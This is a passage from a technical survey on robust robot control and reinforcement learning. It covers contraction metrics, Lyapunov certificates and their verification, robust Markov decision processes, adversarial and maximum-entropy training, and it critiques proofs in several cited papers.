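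A difference in physics is treated as a disturbance $d(x)$, which is the true $\dot{x}$ minus the simulator's at each state, with the same policy acting in both. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) uses this step and lets the limit on $d(x)$ vary with the state. In the scalar example with $|s|$ at most 1, a coefficient error of 0.05 is a disturbance of at most 0.05, and this constant limit gives the tube of 0.5. The state-dependent limit $0.05|s|$ gives $|s'| \le 0.95|s|$, so the perturbed state still converges to zero.

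The guarantee is only as reliable as the bound on the model error. Wei and colleagues say so and treat finding that bound from data as a separate problem.

### ContractionPPO

*ContractionPPO* (Zinage, Harutyunyan et al., 2026) trains a policy and a contraction metric together for a four-legged robot, using a method built on PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy maps the joint configuration to target joint positions, which a simple feedback controller converts into motor torques 200 times a second.

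A second, smaller network produces the metric. Its inputs include the robot's exact position and velocity, which the simulator provides but the policy never receives. Using this privileged information is harmless because the metric is needed only during training. The network outputs a triangular matrix $\Theta$, and the metric is $M = \Theta^\top\Theta$, so the squared length of a gap is never negative. A penalty discourages eigenvalues outside a chosen range.

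Let $e$ be the difference between the robot's state and its desired state, and let $V = e^\top M e$. The loss for contraction is

$$\text{ReLU}\left(\frac{\dot{V} + \alpha V}{V} + \epsilon\right).$$

This hinge loss is zero when $V$ falls at a relative rate of at least $\alpha + \epsilon$, and otherwise grows in proportion to the shortfall. The margin $\epsilon$ is meant to absorb errors in the learned metric. Zinage and colleagues add this loss to the PPO objective with a weight of 0.01. Training took about two hours on a desktop computer, with 4,096 simulated robots running in parallel.

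In the test, the robot had to hold a handstand on a moving platform and stay inside a circle of radius 0.8 metres around its starting point. In the paper's results table, ContractionPPO failed in none of 2,500 episodes, plain PPO in 99%, and RMA, a method that adapts to its surroundings as it runs, in 20%. The paper's text instead gives 10%, 89% and 38% for the three methods, in the same order. With the metric fixed at $M = I$, which is ordinary distance, the robot failed every time, so the learned metric clearly mattered. On the real robot, the policy held the handstand inside the circle in winds of up to 9.6 metres per second, although its training included no such wind.

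### What "certified" would require

Zinage and colleagues call the resulting controller certified and support this with two theorems. The first is supposed to carry contraction over from the simulator to the real robot. In it, they add up bounds on the sizes of the terms in the contraction condition, including the Lipschitz constants of the policy and the metric, and conclude that the closed loop contracts if the total is below $\alpha$.

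The theorem gets the role of $\alpha$ backwards. A larger $\alpha$ requires faster convergence, which should be harder to prove, but it makes the theorem's requirement easier to meet. The unstable system $\dot{x} = x$ is a counterexample. With $M = 1$ the total is 2, so the theorem would certify contraction at $\alpha = 3$. But the left side of the contraction condition is then $2 + 3 = 5$, so the condition fails.

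The mistake is in the proof, where $+\alpha$ becomes $-\alpha$. Correcting the sign does not fix the theorem, because a sum of magnitudes can never be negative. Like the earlier bound from separate Lipschitz constants, the theorem does not account for the direction of the feedback. It also has no term for the difference between the simulator and the robot.

The second theorem is an error tube for disturbances. Zinage and colleagues give its radius as $(d/\alpha)\sqrt{m_{\max}/m_{\min}}$, half the value derived above. The system $\dot{x} = -x + 0.05$ shows which is right. With $M = 1$ the contraction condition holds at $\alpha = 2$, and the disturbance moves the resting point from 0 to 0.05. The formula with $2d/\alpha$ gives 0.05, and the one with $d/\alpha$ gives 0.025. (Some papers define the rate so that squared lengths shrink at $2\alpha$. Under that convention $d/\alpha$ is correct.)

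Even the corrected tube needs the contraction condition to hold at every state in a region that the robot never leaves. Training penalizes violations only at sampled states and only in the direction of the current error $e$, whereas the condition covers all directions. With 24 steps per update and at most 15,000 updates, the 4,096 simulated robots visit at most about 1.5 billion states. That is a small sample because the metric's inputs describe roughly 30 physical quantities, and a grid with just two values for each would have about a billion points. Most of the samples also come from earlier versions of the policy, whose closed loops were different.

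The theorems also assume smooth dynamics, but a robot balancing on two feet depends on contacts that can slip or lift off.

The handstand results are still strong evidence that the extra loss produces a better policy. But that evidence comes from trials, and the theorems do not extend it to untested conditions.

### A metric inside the reward

Cho, Tsukamoto and Tran (2025), in *Contraction-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Control with Statistical Robustness*, use the metric differently. Their method, CARL, trains a policy to follow a given path. It first learns a model of the dynamics from recorded data, then uses the model to learn a metric $M$. The policy's reward at each step is

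$$\frac{1}{1 + e^\top M e},$$

where $e$ is the distance from the path. The reward is 1 on the path and falls toward 0 far away from it.

An error in the learned model distorts $M$, but the reward still peaks where $e$ is zero. Cho and colleagues say this is probably why CARL tolerates poor models better than C3M, an earlier method that trains the policy directly on the contraction condition. On a simulated car, the two had almost the same tracking error (1.07 for CARL and 1.06 for C3M) when the model was trained on 100,000 samples spread over all states. With only 10,000 samples, all close to the intended paths, C3M's error rose to 10.8 and CARL's to 1.47. CARL also tracked better than C3M and PPO on a wheeled robot, a flapping-wing drone and a six-legged robot, each tested from five starting points on one path.

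The theory assumes that a contracting policy exists and that training finds the exact optimum for the reward. The tracking error then goes to zero for any discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, but it shrinks exponentially only if $\gamma$ is below $e^{2\lambda\Delta t} - 1$, where $\Delta t$ is the time step and $\lambda$ is the rate at which the contracting policy reduces this reward's shortfall from 1. With the target rate of 0.5 and the wheeled robot's 10 steps per second, this limit is at most about 0.105, while the experiments used a discount factor of 0.99.

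A third theorem accounts for errors in the learned model. It uses the largest model error on each of several trajectories held out from fitting. If these errors are exchangeable with the largest error on a new run of the contracting policy (roughly, if every ordering of them is equally likely), then a high quantile of the held-out errors is an upper bound on the new one with known probability. This bound replaces $d$ in an error tube. The theorem also requires the trained policy to have a lower total tracking error than the contracting one.

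Exchangeability is hard to justify when the recorded trajectories come from a different controller. The achievable confidence also depends on the number of recordings. Cho and colleagues used five held-out trajectories for validation on each robot, which would support a finite limit with at most $5/6$ (83%) confidence.

The theorem as stated is also vacuous. It takes the square root of the summed squared errors, divides it by the number of steps $\kappa$, and bounds the result as $\kappa$ goes to infinity. For a constant error $c$ this is $c\sqrt{\kappa}/\kappa$, which goes to zero however large $c$ is, so any policy with bounded error meets the bound. Dividing by $\sqrt{\kappa}$ instead would give the root-mean-square error, which is presumably the intended quantity.

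### Lyapunov functions and regions of attraction

Contraction compares two trajectories, while a Lyapunov function $V$ compares one trajectory with a target state. $V$ is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and lower after every step. For $s' = 0.9s$, the function $V = s^2$ works because each step multiplies it by 0.81.

The same function can cover a whole uncertainty set. With a coefficient error $\delta$, each step multiplies $s^2$ by $(0.9+\delta)^2$, which is below 1 for every $\delta$ between −0.05 and 0.05. Because $s^2$ shrinks at each step for any of these values, $\delta$ may also drift or jump within this range during a run.

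Real motors have limits, so stability usually holds only from a set of starting states called the region of attraction. Suppose the motor in the scalar example can push with a force of at most 0.05. The policy $u = -0.2s$ then reaches its limit at $|s| = 0.25$. Beyond that point a positive state follows $s' = 1.1s - 0.05$, which shrinks only if $s$ is below 0.5. Above 0.5, the state grows without bound. If the true coefficient is 1.15 instead of 1.1, the boundary drops to 0.33. A start at 0.4 then converges to zero in the simulator but diverges on the real machine.

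We can certify part of the region of attraction by choosing a level $c$ and considering all states with $V < c$. If $V$ decreases everywhere in this set except at the target, no trajectory can leave it, since leaving would require $V$ to rise. The whole set must lie inside the region where the decrease has been checked.

### Checking every state

For a neural network policy, researchers usually train $V$ as a second network. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) separates training from verification, because a training loss of zero shows that the Lyapunov conditions hold only at the sampled states. To verify the whole region, the method divides it into rectangles and uses an optimization program to compute an upper bound on the change in $V$ over one step from each rectangle. If the bound is negative,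 $V$ decreases throughout the rectangle. The program represents each ReLU exactly, with a binary variable for whether it is on or off, and bounds the nonlinear dynamics above and below by linear functions. If verification fails, training resumes with the problem states added to the data.

The two test systems, a pendulum and a vehicle following a circular path, have two state variables each. The policy has 177 parameters and the Lyapunov networks have about 330. Training and checking usually took between two and six minutes. One network design guarantees by its structure that $V$ is positive away from the target, so only the decrease has to be checked. On the pendulum, this design certified a region more than twice as large, on average, as a quadratic function did, but on the vehicle the quadratic function certified the larger region. The check leaves out a small neighbourhood of the target,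 where the decrease is too small to verify numerically, so the proof shows that the state gets close to the target but not that it converges. The proof also assumes that the dynamics are known exactly.

Wei and colleagues allow for a disturbance and use branch and bound. To show that a function $\Phi$ is positive on a rectangle, the method computes its value at the centre and subtracts the most it could fall between there and a corner. If the result is positive, $\Phi$ is positive on the whole rectangle. Otherwise, the method cuts the rectangle in half and repeats the test on each half. The search ends if it finds a point where $\Phi$ is negative, which is a counterexample.

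The scalar example with the limited motor shows how much the size of a proof depends on the tightness of the Lipschitz bound. Take $V = |s|$, and let $\Phi = |s| - |s'|$ be the decrease per step. On the interval from 0.1 to 0.4, $\Phi$ is 0.025 at the centre and 0.01 at both ends, and its Lipschitz constant is 0.1. The value at the centre therefore implies that $\Phi$ is at least $0.025 - 0.1 \times 0.15 = 0.01$ on the whole interval, so one evaluation completes the proof. Combining the separate constants of the policy and the dynamics gives a looser bound of $1 + 1.3 = 2.3$ on the Lipschitz constant, and the proof then needs 30 subintervals. If each further state variable multiplied the number by 30, six variables would take 729 million rectangles.

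Wei and colleagues reduce the number of rectangles by using bounds on the curvature of their networks as well as Lipschitz constants. In the worst case, with $n$ state variables and a tolerance of $\delta$, the number grows like $(1/\delta)^n$ with Lipschitz constants alone and like $(1/\delta)^{n/2}$ with curvature bounds added. The second number is much smaller but still grows exponentially in $n$.

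To cover disturbances, they require $V$ to fall even when the disturbance pushes in the direction that raises $V$ fastest. Close to the target, the disturbance can outweigh the controller, so the proof shows only that the state ends up near the target and stays there. On a pendulum with an oscillating outside torque and unmodelled friction, the certified region covered 72% to 75% of the states under consideration, compared with 23% for a standard linear controller and 29% for an earlier neural method.

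The same search can run over states and physical parameters together. An uncertain mass becomes another dimension of the rectangle, and the proof then covers every combination of state and mass. If the dynamics depend linearly on the uncertain quantities, the worst case is always at an extreme value, so checking the extremes is enough. For example, a pendulum's acceleration is linear in one over its mass, so checking the lightest and heaviest masses covers everything in between. Wei and colleagues describe this as an extension of their method, but their own experiments use disturbances.

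### How large the system can be

The table shows how long Wei and colleagues took to check that $V$ decreases for their smallest Lyapunov networks, using a high-end graphics card.

| System | State variables | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 0.7 seconds |
| Third-order system | 3 | 1.3 seconds |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 13 seconds |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | 8.4 minutes |
| SCARA robot arm | 8 | 9.5 hours |

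Going from six variables to eight multiplied the verification time by 68, or about 8 for each added variable. The two systems differ, so this factor is only a rough guide, but at that rate verifying a four-legged robot with 30 variables would take more than $10^{17}$ years. Each uncertain parameter in a joint check also adds a variable. Older tools reach their limits on smaller systems. For example, dReal, a general-purpose solver, had not finished verifying the cart-pole system after four hours.

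Large state spaces are a bigger obstacle to proving stability than large networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) compares thirteen verification tools. One of the networks is an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but the tools check only whether small changes to a particular image can alter its label. A stability proof, by contrast, has to cover a whole region of states. One of the competition's benchmarks involves verifying safety properties over an entire bounded state space, and its nine control tasks have between two and six state variables.

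Another benchmark concerns the stability of a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane. It replaces the equations of motion with a small ReLU network trained to imitate them, so the tools don't have to handle sines and cosines. A successful proof therefore applies only to the network. Extending it to the original equations would require bounding the network's error and treating that error as a disturbance. Extending it to a real quadrotor would also require accounting for the difference between the quadrotor and those equations.

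The reliability of a proof also depends on the program that produced it. Ladner and colleagues counted one incorrect answer or missing counterexample from the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, which solved 3,164 problems in the main part of the competition. They counted 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth. One of their long-term goals is for tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

### Optimality, stability and return

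A policy that performs very well in the nominal environment is not necessarily robust to small changes. *Guaranteed Margins for LQG Regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed this for LQG controllers, which estimate the state from noisy measurements and apply feedback to the estimate. These controllers are optimal for linear systems with quadratic costs and Gaussian noise, but they have no guaranteed tolerance to errors in the model.

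Doyle's example has two state variables, one motor and one sensor. As the cost weights and the noise in the state increase, the error in motor strength that the optimal controller can tolerate shrinks toward zero. When both are 60 in his units, a motor just over 1% stronger than the model assumes makes the system unstable. The same feedback gains applied to the true state would keep the system stable with any motor above a fifth of its nominal strength. The optimal controller is fragile because it combines feedback with a state estimator that relies on the same slightly wrong model.

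Stability does not guarantee a high return. A robot that locks its joints and stands still may be very stable, but it earns no reward for walking. ContractionPPO's desired state includes joint targets that the policy outputs, so converging to them is useful only if the targets are good.

A stable system can also lose almost all its return under a small disturbance. Suppose the scalar system earns a reward of 1 at each step while $|s|$ is below 0.1 and nothing otherwise. If it starts at the target, its nominal return is 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$. A constant push of 0.05 moves the state out of the rewarded zone after three steps, and the state settles at 0.5. The return falls to 2.97, even though the state stays within the error tube.

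If the reward changes gradually with the state, the tube does limit the loss. When the reward's slope is at most 1, a gap of at most 0.5 lowers the reward by at most 0.5 per step, or 50 in total. The Lipschitz bound is slightly lower, at 45.4, because it also accounts for the time the gap takes to build up.

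## Robust Markov decision processes and worst-case training

The bounds and certificates so far mostly start from a given policy and limit the damage that changed dynamics can do to it. A robust Markov decision process makes the damage part of the choice of policy. The designer specifies an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$ of possible dynamics and looks for the policy with the best worst case:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{P \in \mathcal{P}}\; J(\pi, P),$$

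where $J(\pi, P)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ under dynamics $P$. The problem resembles a game in which the designer picks a policy and an adversary, who knows the policy, picks the dynamics. A solution comes with a guarantee, because the policy earns at least the max-min value in every environment in the set. The difficulty lies in finding the solution, and the shape of the set largely determines whether anyone can.

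### Rectangular sets and the robust Bellman equation

In a rectangular set, the dynamics at one state place no restriction on the dynamics at another. Grand-Clément tests for this by combining any two environments in the set into a hybrid that uses the transition probabilities of one at some states and those of the other everywhere else. If every such hybrid is also in the set, the set is s-rectangular. If the set also contains every hybrid that uses different environments for different actions at the same state, it is (s,a)-rectangular. A common (s,a)-rectangular set allows every next-state distribution within a fixed distance of the nominal one, separately for each state and action.

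For an (s,a)-rectangular set, write $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ for the next-state distributions allowed after action $a$ in state $s$, and $V(s)$ for the best worst-case value from $s$. After one step, the designer faces the same problem again from the new state $x$, where the best worst-case value is $V(x)$. The most harmful first step is therefore the one that minimizes the average of $V(x)$, which gives the robust Bellman equation:

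$$V(s) = \max_a\left[r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}_{s,a}} \sum_x p(x)\,V(x)\right].$$

This argument needs rectangularity because it computes a separate minimum for every state and action. In a rectangular set, the minimizing distributions together form a single environment in the set, so $V$ is the policy's actual value in that environment. In other sets, there may be no single environment that combines all the minimizing distributions.

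The equation can be solved by iteration. If two guesses for $V$ differ by at most $d$ at every state, their averages under any $p$ also differ by at most $d$, and so do the minima and the maxima. The right-hand sides then differ by at most $\gamma d$, so each round of substituting the latest guess shrinks the error by a factor of $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an initial error of 100 falls below 0.1 after 688 rounds. (This contraction concerns value estimates, not the trajectories of a robot.)

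With an (s,a)-rectangular set, some optimal policy is deterministic. An s-rectangular set can limit the total change across all actions in a state, in which case randomizing may help. Suppose two actions both lead to a state worth 100, and the adversary can redirect a total probability of 0.1, split between the actions, to a state worth 0. If the policy always takes the same action, the adversary applies the whole 0.1 to that action and the expected value is 90. If the policy tosses a fair coin, it takes each action only half the time, so the expected value is 95 however the adversary splits the 0.1.

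Such shared budgets make the guarantee less pessimistic but make each round of the iteration harder to compute. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026) reduces each round to a few simple projection problems. The resulting algorithms run several orders of magnitude faster than commercial solvers and often take only a logarithmic factor longer than solving the ordinary problem.

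### One backup with a total variation set

A backup is one evaluation of the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. Suppose a walking robot can take a long step, which leads to a good stride worth 90 with probability 0.70, a stumble worth 60 with probability 0.25, and a fall worth 0 with probability 0.05. The nominal average is 78. If the set has a total variation radius $\rho = 0.1$, the adversary can move up to 0.1 of probability. It does the most harm by taking this from the best next state and giving it to the worst:

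| Next state | Value | Nominal probability | Worst-case probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good stride | 90 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Stumble | 60 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Fall | 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The average drops to 69. With a reward of 1 for the step and $\gamma = 0.99$, the backup gives $1 + 0.99 \times 69 = 69.3$, compared with 78.2 in the nominal environment. If the radius were larger than 0.70, the adversary would remove all the probability from the good stride and then start removing it from the stumble.

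Under the nominal dynamics, the short step always leads to a state worth 77, which is slightly worse than the long step's average. In the worst case, the short step averages $0.9 \times 77 = 69.3$ and the long step averages 69, so the robust policy takes the short step.

With many next states, sorting them by value solves the problem. The proofs in Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, use an equivalent formula with a single unknown $c$:

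$$\min_p \sum_x p(x)V(x) = \max_c\left[\sum_x P(x)\min(V(x),c) - \rho\,\Big(c - \min_x V(x)\Big)\right],$$

where $P$ is the nominal distribution and $c$ ranges between the lowest and highest values. For the long step, the maximum is at $c = 90$ and again gives 69.

Applying the backup repeatedly also gives the worst case of the simulation lemma. With $\rho = 0.01$, the adversary gives a robot that would otherwise never fall a 1% risk of a permanent fall at every step. The robot's return is then 50.25, as in Lobel and Parr's example.

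The total variation set allows the adversary to choose any state as the next state, including ones that physics rules out. For example, a robot standing still can be on its back 20 milliseconds later. Sets based on the Kullback–Leibler or χ² divergence exclude this, because they allow only next states that have positive probability in the nominal environment.

### One friction coefficient, many states

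Rectangularity has a price when a single physical quantity affects many states. Suppose a robot has to push a crate across a floor and then climb a ramp made of the same material. Low friction helps with the crate and high friction helps with the ramp. Let $f$ run from 0 (slippery) to 1 (rough), with these chances of success:

$$\text{crate: } 0.9 - 0.3f, \qquad \text{ramp: } 0.6 + 0.3f.$$

The chance of completing both tasks is the product of the chances of completing each. It is lowest at the two extremes of friction, where it is $0.9 \times 0.6 = 0.54$. The smallest rectangular set that contains all these environments also contains one that is rough under the crate and slippery on the ramp, where the chance is $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$. The guarantee of at least 36% success holds, but it is based on an environment that cannot exist if the whole floor has one friction coefficient.

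The extra pessimism can also change the decision. If a detour succeeds 45% of the time at any friction, the solution to the rectangular problem is to take the detour, although the direct route is better at every possible value of $f$.

Sometimes rectangularity does not make the worst case more pessimistic. In the scalar system, the largest $\delta$ is always the most harmful, so the worst member of the rectangular set has a constant $\delta$. Rectangularity adds pessimism when different states have different worst cases. A rectangular set may even be more realistic for a floor with wet patches, where friction varies from place to place.

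The uncertainty set also affects how much a policy gains from memory. One of Grand-Clément's examples amounts to a machine with two buttons, only one of which leads to a reward of 1. The machine returns to its starting position after each attempt. The rewarding button never changes, but the designer doesn't know which one it is. A policy without memory can do no better than press at random, for a return of 24.9 at $\gamma = 0.99$. A policy that remembers the result of its first press gets a return of 49.3, close to the maximum of 49.7. If an adversary can swap the buttons before every press, memory is useless and 24.9 is the best possible guarantee. Protecting a robot of unknown but constant mass against changes at every step therefore gives up what the robot could gain by learning its mass.

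### General sets and structured sets

For general uncertainty sets, even finding the worst case of a *fixed* policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. Grand-Clément's proof encodes the well-known hard problem of deciding whether a map of cities and one-way roads has a round trip that visits every city exactly once. Each city becomes a state, and the policy earns 1 whenever it is in the starting city. The adversary chooses the probability of taking each road to keep the policy away from the starting city for as long as possible. The probabilities of leaving each city must add up to 1, and so must the probabilities of entering it. With $n$ cities, the return can fall to $1/(1-\gamma^n)$ only if a complete round trip exists, so computing the worst case would also solve the round-trip problem. The condition on entering probabilities makes the uncertainty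 set non-rectangular because it links the roads out of different cities.

Not every non-rectangular problem is hard. If the only uncertain quantity is a friction coefficient, an engineer can evaluate a policy at many values of it. The difficulty comes from uncertainty sets that link many quantities.

Grand-Clément also proves that rectangularity is close to necessary for the method. The robust Bellman equation gives the right answer for every reward function, starting distribution and discount factor only if the uncertainty set is s-rectangular once mixtures of its members are included. For any other set, the equation still has a unique solution, but for some problems that solution is the value for a larger, rectangular set.

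Some non-rectangular uncertainty sets are also tractable if the rewards are restricted. In a factor model, each next-state distribution is a fixed mixture of a few uncertain distributions that many states share. If the reward depends only on the current state and action, the worst case over this set equals the worst case over its rectangular extension, so the standard iteration works without adding pessimism. This holds because the same version of each shared distribution, the one with the lowest average value, is the most harmful for every state that uses it. The friction example lacks this property because rough floors hurt at one state and help at another. If the reward also depends on the next state, evaluating a policy is NP-hard even with a single shared distribution.

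Another kind of uncertainty set limits how often the dynamics can depart from the nominal ones. The designer adds a counter of departures to the state and solves the enlarged problem. For the robot with a 1% risk of a permanent fall, one departure lowers the guaranteed return from 100 to only 99.0, and ten lower it to 90.9, compared with 50.25 when there is no limit. The policy needs the number of past departures as an input, but a robot that observes only its own motion may be unable to tell a departure from an unlucky outcome under the nominal dynamics.

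### How many samples a robust policy needs

When the nominal dynamics are available only through a simulator, the designer has to estimate them from samples. The standard theory assumes finitely many states and actions and a simulator that can start from any of them. In ordinary reinforcement learning, getting within $\eta$ of the best return takes on the order of $1/((1-\gamma)^3\eta^2)$ samples for each state and action, ignoring logarithmic factors. For total variation sets of radius $\rho$, Shi and colleagues prove that it is enough to have on the order of

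$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2\,\max(1-\gamma,\,\rho)\,\eta^2}.$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\rho = 0.1$, this is ten times fewer samples than the ordinary problem needs. Fewer are needed because the adversary can move a probability of $\rho$ from every state to the worst state, so no state can be much better than any other. The gap between the best and worst robust values is at most $1/(1-\gamma+\gamma\rho)$, which is 9.2 here, compared with 100 in the ordinary problem. A smaller gap makes the averages easier to estimate.

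These formulas show how the required number of samples grows, but they are not useful for choosing an actual sample size. With the constant in the published proof, it takes more than 100 billion samples of each state-action pair to guarantee an error of at most 10 out of 100 at $\rho = 0.1$ with 95% confidence.

Robust training with the χ² divergence can require many samples. This divergence averages the squared relative change in probability, so the adversary can make rare events many times more likely. If a fall has a nominal probability of 1 in 10,000, a χ² set of size 1 allows it to rise to about 1 in 100. Estimating the worst case then requires enough samples to measure an event that the simulator almost never generates. With a total variation set of radius 0.01, the adversary can add 1 percentage point to the probability of a fall even if no fall occurs in the samples. Shi and colleagues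 show that the number of samples needed for χ² sets grows linearly with the size of the set when the set is large.

Work from 2026 extends the theory to the average reward per step over an unlimited run, without discounting. Yang, Chen and Chi (2026), in *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, find the minimum number of samples for total variation sets, up to logarithmic factors. Their result depends on the bias span, which measures how much total reward a bad starting state costs compared with a good one before both settle to the same long-run average. Let $H_0$ be the span in the nominal problem and $H_\rho$ the span in the robust one. The number of samples per state and action is of the order

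$$\frac{1}{\eta^2}\times\begin{cases}\min(H_0,H_\rho) & \text{if } \eta \text{ is above about } \rho H_0,\\[2pt] \min(H_0,H_\rho)+\rho H_\rho^2 & \text{if } \eta \text{ is below it.}\end{cases}$$

The threshold arises because the best robust average is at most $\rho H_0$ below the best nominal average. If the tolerated error is larger than that, solving the nominal problem is good enough. If it is smaller, the additional term can dominate. With $H_0 = H_\rho = 20$ and $\rho = 0.1$, the additional term triples the number of samples, from 20 to 60 in units of $1/\eta^2$.

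This result is compatible with the smaller number of samples needed in the discounted case. If the adversary can move the full probability $\rho$ at every state and action, the span $H_\rho$ can't exceed $1/\rho$, and the additional term is then no larger than $H_\rho$. Yang and colleagues also allow smaller radii at some states and actions. The span can then be larger, which is when robustness substantially increases the number of samples needed.

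Their theorem assumes that under every policy and every environment in the set, the system has a single group of states it keeps returning to. *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Chen and Si, 2026) weakens this condition and covers s-rectangular as well as (s,a)-rectangular sets. Its bound for learning a policy contains the factor $1/p_{\min}^2$, where $p_{\min}$ is the smallest positive transition probability in the nominal environment. If the rarest transition has a probability of 0.001, this factor is a million. For total variation and Wasserstein sets, any positive radius satisfies the paper's structural condition, while divergence-based sets must be small enough to keep every nominal transition possible.

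All of these theorems concern finding the best policy for a given uncertainty set. They assume samples from the nominal environment, so they provide no evidence that the real dynamics lie in the set. If a separate analysis of real data shows that the set contains the real dynamics with 95% probability, the worst-case guarantee holds on the real system with at least 95% probability. If the designer instead chose the set for convenience, the probability that the guarantee holds on the real system is unknown.

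### Training against an adversary

For a robot with continuous states and a neural network policy, computing the exact minimum at every state is usually impossible. Deep reinforcement learning often trains a second network to find harmful disturbances instead. This weakens the guarantee because the policy's return against any one adversary is at least as high as its true worst-case return. A poorly trained adversary can therefore make a policy look more robust than it is.

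Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained an adversary to apply forces to parts of simulated robots, such as the feet of a walker. The policy and the adversary improved in turns. In tests that changed the robots' mass or friction, these policies generally earned more reward than policies trained without an adversary. But alternating training does not always lead to the max-min solution. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, showed that it can destabilize even a linear system with quadratic costs.

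Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, have the adversary interfere with the robot's actions. In one version, the adversary's action $b$ replaces the policy's action $a$ with probability $\alpha$. The next-state distribution is then

$$(1-\alpha)\,P(\cdot \mid s,a) + \alpha\,P(\cdot \mid s,b),$$

which is within a total variation distance of $\alpha$ from the nominal one. Unlike the full total variation set, this one excludes physically impossible jumps, since every outcome results from an action that the robot could have taken. For finite problems, Tessler and colleagues prove that an iterative algorithm finds the optimal policy. Their deep version approximates both players with neural networks, and the proof does not extend to it. In simulated robot tasks, it often coped better with changed masses than the same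 training method without an adversary, and in some tasks it also did better without any disturbance.

In the other version, the robot carries out the blend $(1-\alpha)a + \alpha b$. In the scalar system, with $\alpha = 0.1$ and adversarial forces of at most 0.2, the policy $u = -0.2s$ gives $s' = 0.92s$ plus a push of up to 0.02. A coefficient error of 0.05 would instead give $s' = 0.95s$. The adversary can reproduce this error while $|s|$ is at most ⅔, but at $s = 1$ it can raise the next state only to 0.94. The guarantee against action errors therefore covers this parameter error only in part of the state space, even though changed actions can have the same effect as changed physics in this system.

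Abdullah, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Robust Reinforcement Learning*, have the adversary change the simulator's own parameters instead. It has to keep the average squared Wasserstein distance from the nominal dynamics below a limit. Friction can then be one number for the whole environment, which avoids the impossible floor in the crate example. But the set is no longer rectangular, so the robust Bellman equation isn't available. To find a harmful change, the method approximates the return as linear in the parameters and the squared distance as quadratic. Minimizing the approximate return has an exact solution,

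$$\Delta\phi = -\sqrt{\frac{2c}{g^\top H^{-1} g}}\;H^{-1}g,$$

where $\Delta\phi$ is the change in the parameters, $g$ is the gradient of the return, $H$ is the curvature matrix of the squared distance and $c$ is the limit. The method estimates $g$ and $H$ by running the simulator at slightly different parameter values.

The formula is exact only for the approximate problem. In the scalar example, the cost has a slope of 83 at $\delta = 0$, so a linear estimate gives a cost of 17.5 at $\delta = 0.10$, where the true cost is 100. Repeating the calculation in small steps reduces this error, but the search can still stop at a local worst case and miss a more harmful setting. In simulated locomotion tasks with altered physical parameters, the method's policies kept more of their return than those from several earlier methods.

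### Robustness from entropy

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning rewards random behaviour by adding a bonus at each step, proportional to the entropy of the policy's action distribution. Although training involves no adversary, practitioners had noticed that the resulting policies often tolerate disturbances. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, identified sets of environments for which this robustness can be proved.

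For changed dynamics, the set depends on the policy. With finitely many states and actions, it contains every $P'$ that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\sum_{a,x}\frac{P(x\mid s_t,a)}{P'(x\mid s_t,a)}\right]\le c,$$

where the average is over nominal runs of $T$ steps and the inner sum covers every action and every next state that is possible under $P$. If all rewards are positive, the undiscounted return under any such $P'$ is at least

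$$T\exp\left(\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\tfrac{1}{T}\log r_t + \mathcal{H}_\pi(s_t) + \mathcal{H}_P(s_t,a_t)\right)\right]-c\right).$$

Here $\mathcal{H}_\pi$ is the entropy of the policy's action and $\mathcal{H}_P$ that of the nominal next state.

The proof expresses the return under $P'$ as an average over nominal runs, each weighted by the ratio of its probability under $P'$ to its probability under $P$. Taking logarithms and applying Jensen's inequality (the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms) gives a lower bound with a penalty for the difference between $P$ and $P'$. The condition that defines the set limits this penalty to $c$ minus the total entropy, so higher entropy gives a better guarantee. This step involves no trained adversary.

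The guarantee is usually too weak for long runs. Suppose the robot has two actions, each with a 99% chance of staying upright and a 1% chance of falling. The inner sum for $P' = P$ is 4, so the set contains the nominal environment only if $c$ is at least $T\log 4$. The exponent then falls by $\log 4 - \log 2 - 0.056 = 0.637$ at every step, even for a policy that chooses its actions uniformly at random. Over 100 steps with a reward of 1 each, the bound guarantees a return of about $2\times10^{-26}$.

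The theorem also applies to training on the logarithm of the reward, with an added bonus for unpredictable next states, whereas ordinary maximum-entropy training uses the reward itself. The practical case for the method therefore rests mainly on experiments. In one, a simulated robot arm learned to push an object to a goal and was then tested with an obstacle in the way. The maximum-entropy policy had learned several routes and often got the object past the obstacle, while the standard policy kept pushing the object into it. In locomotion tasks with altered physics, maximum-entropy training was competitive with the action-robust methods of Tessler and colleagues and is simpler to run.

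## Domain randomization and what is proved about it

Domain randomization replaces the adversary of max-min training with chance. The engineer picks the uncertain parameters of the simulator, such as mass, friction and motor strength, and gives each one a range. At the start of every training episode the simulator draws a value for each parameter and keeps it until the episode ends. Training then looks for the policy with the best average return:

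$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\nu}\left[J(\pi, P_\xi)\right],$$

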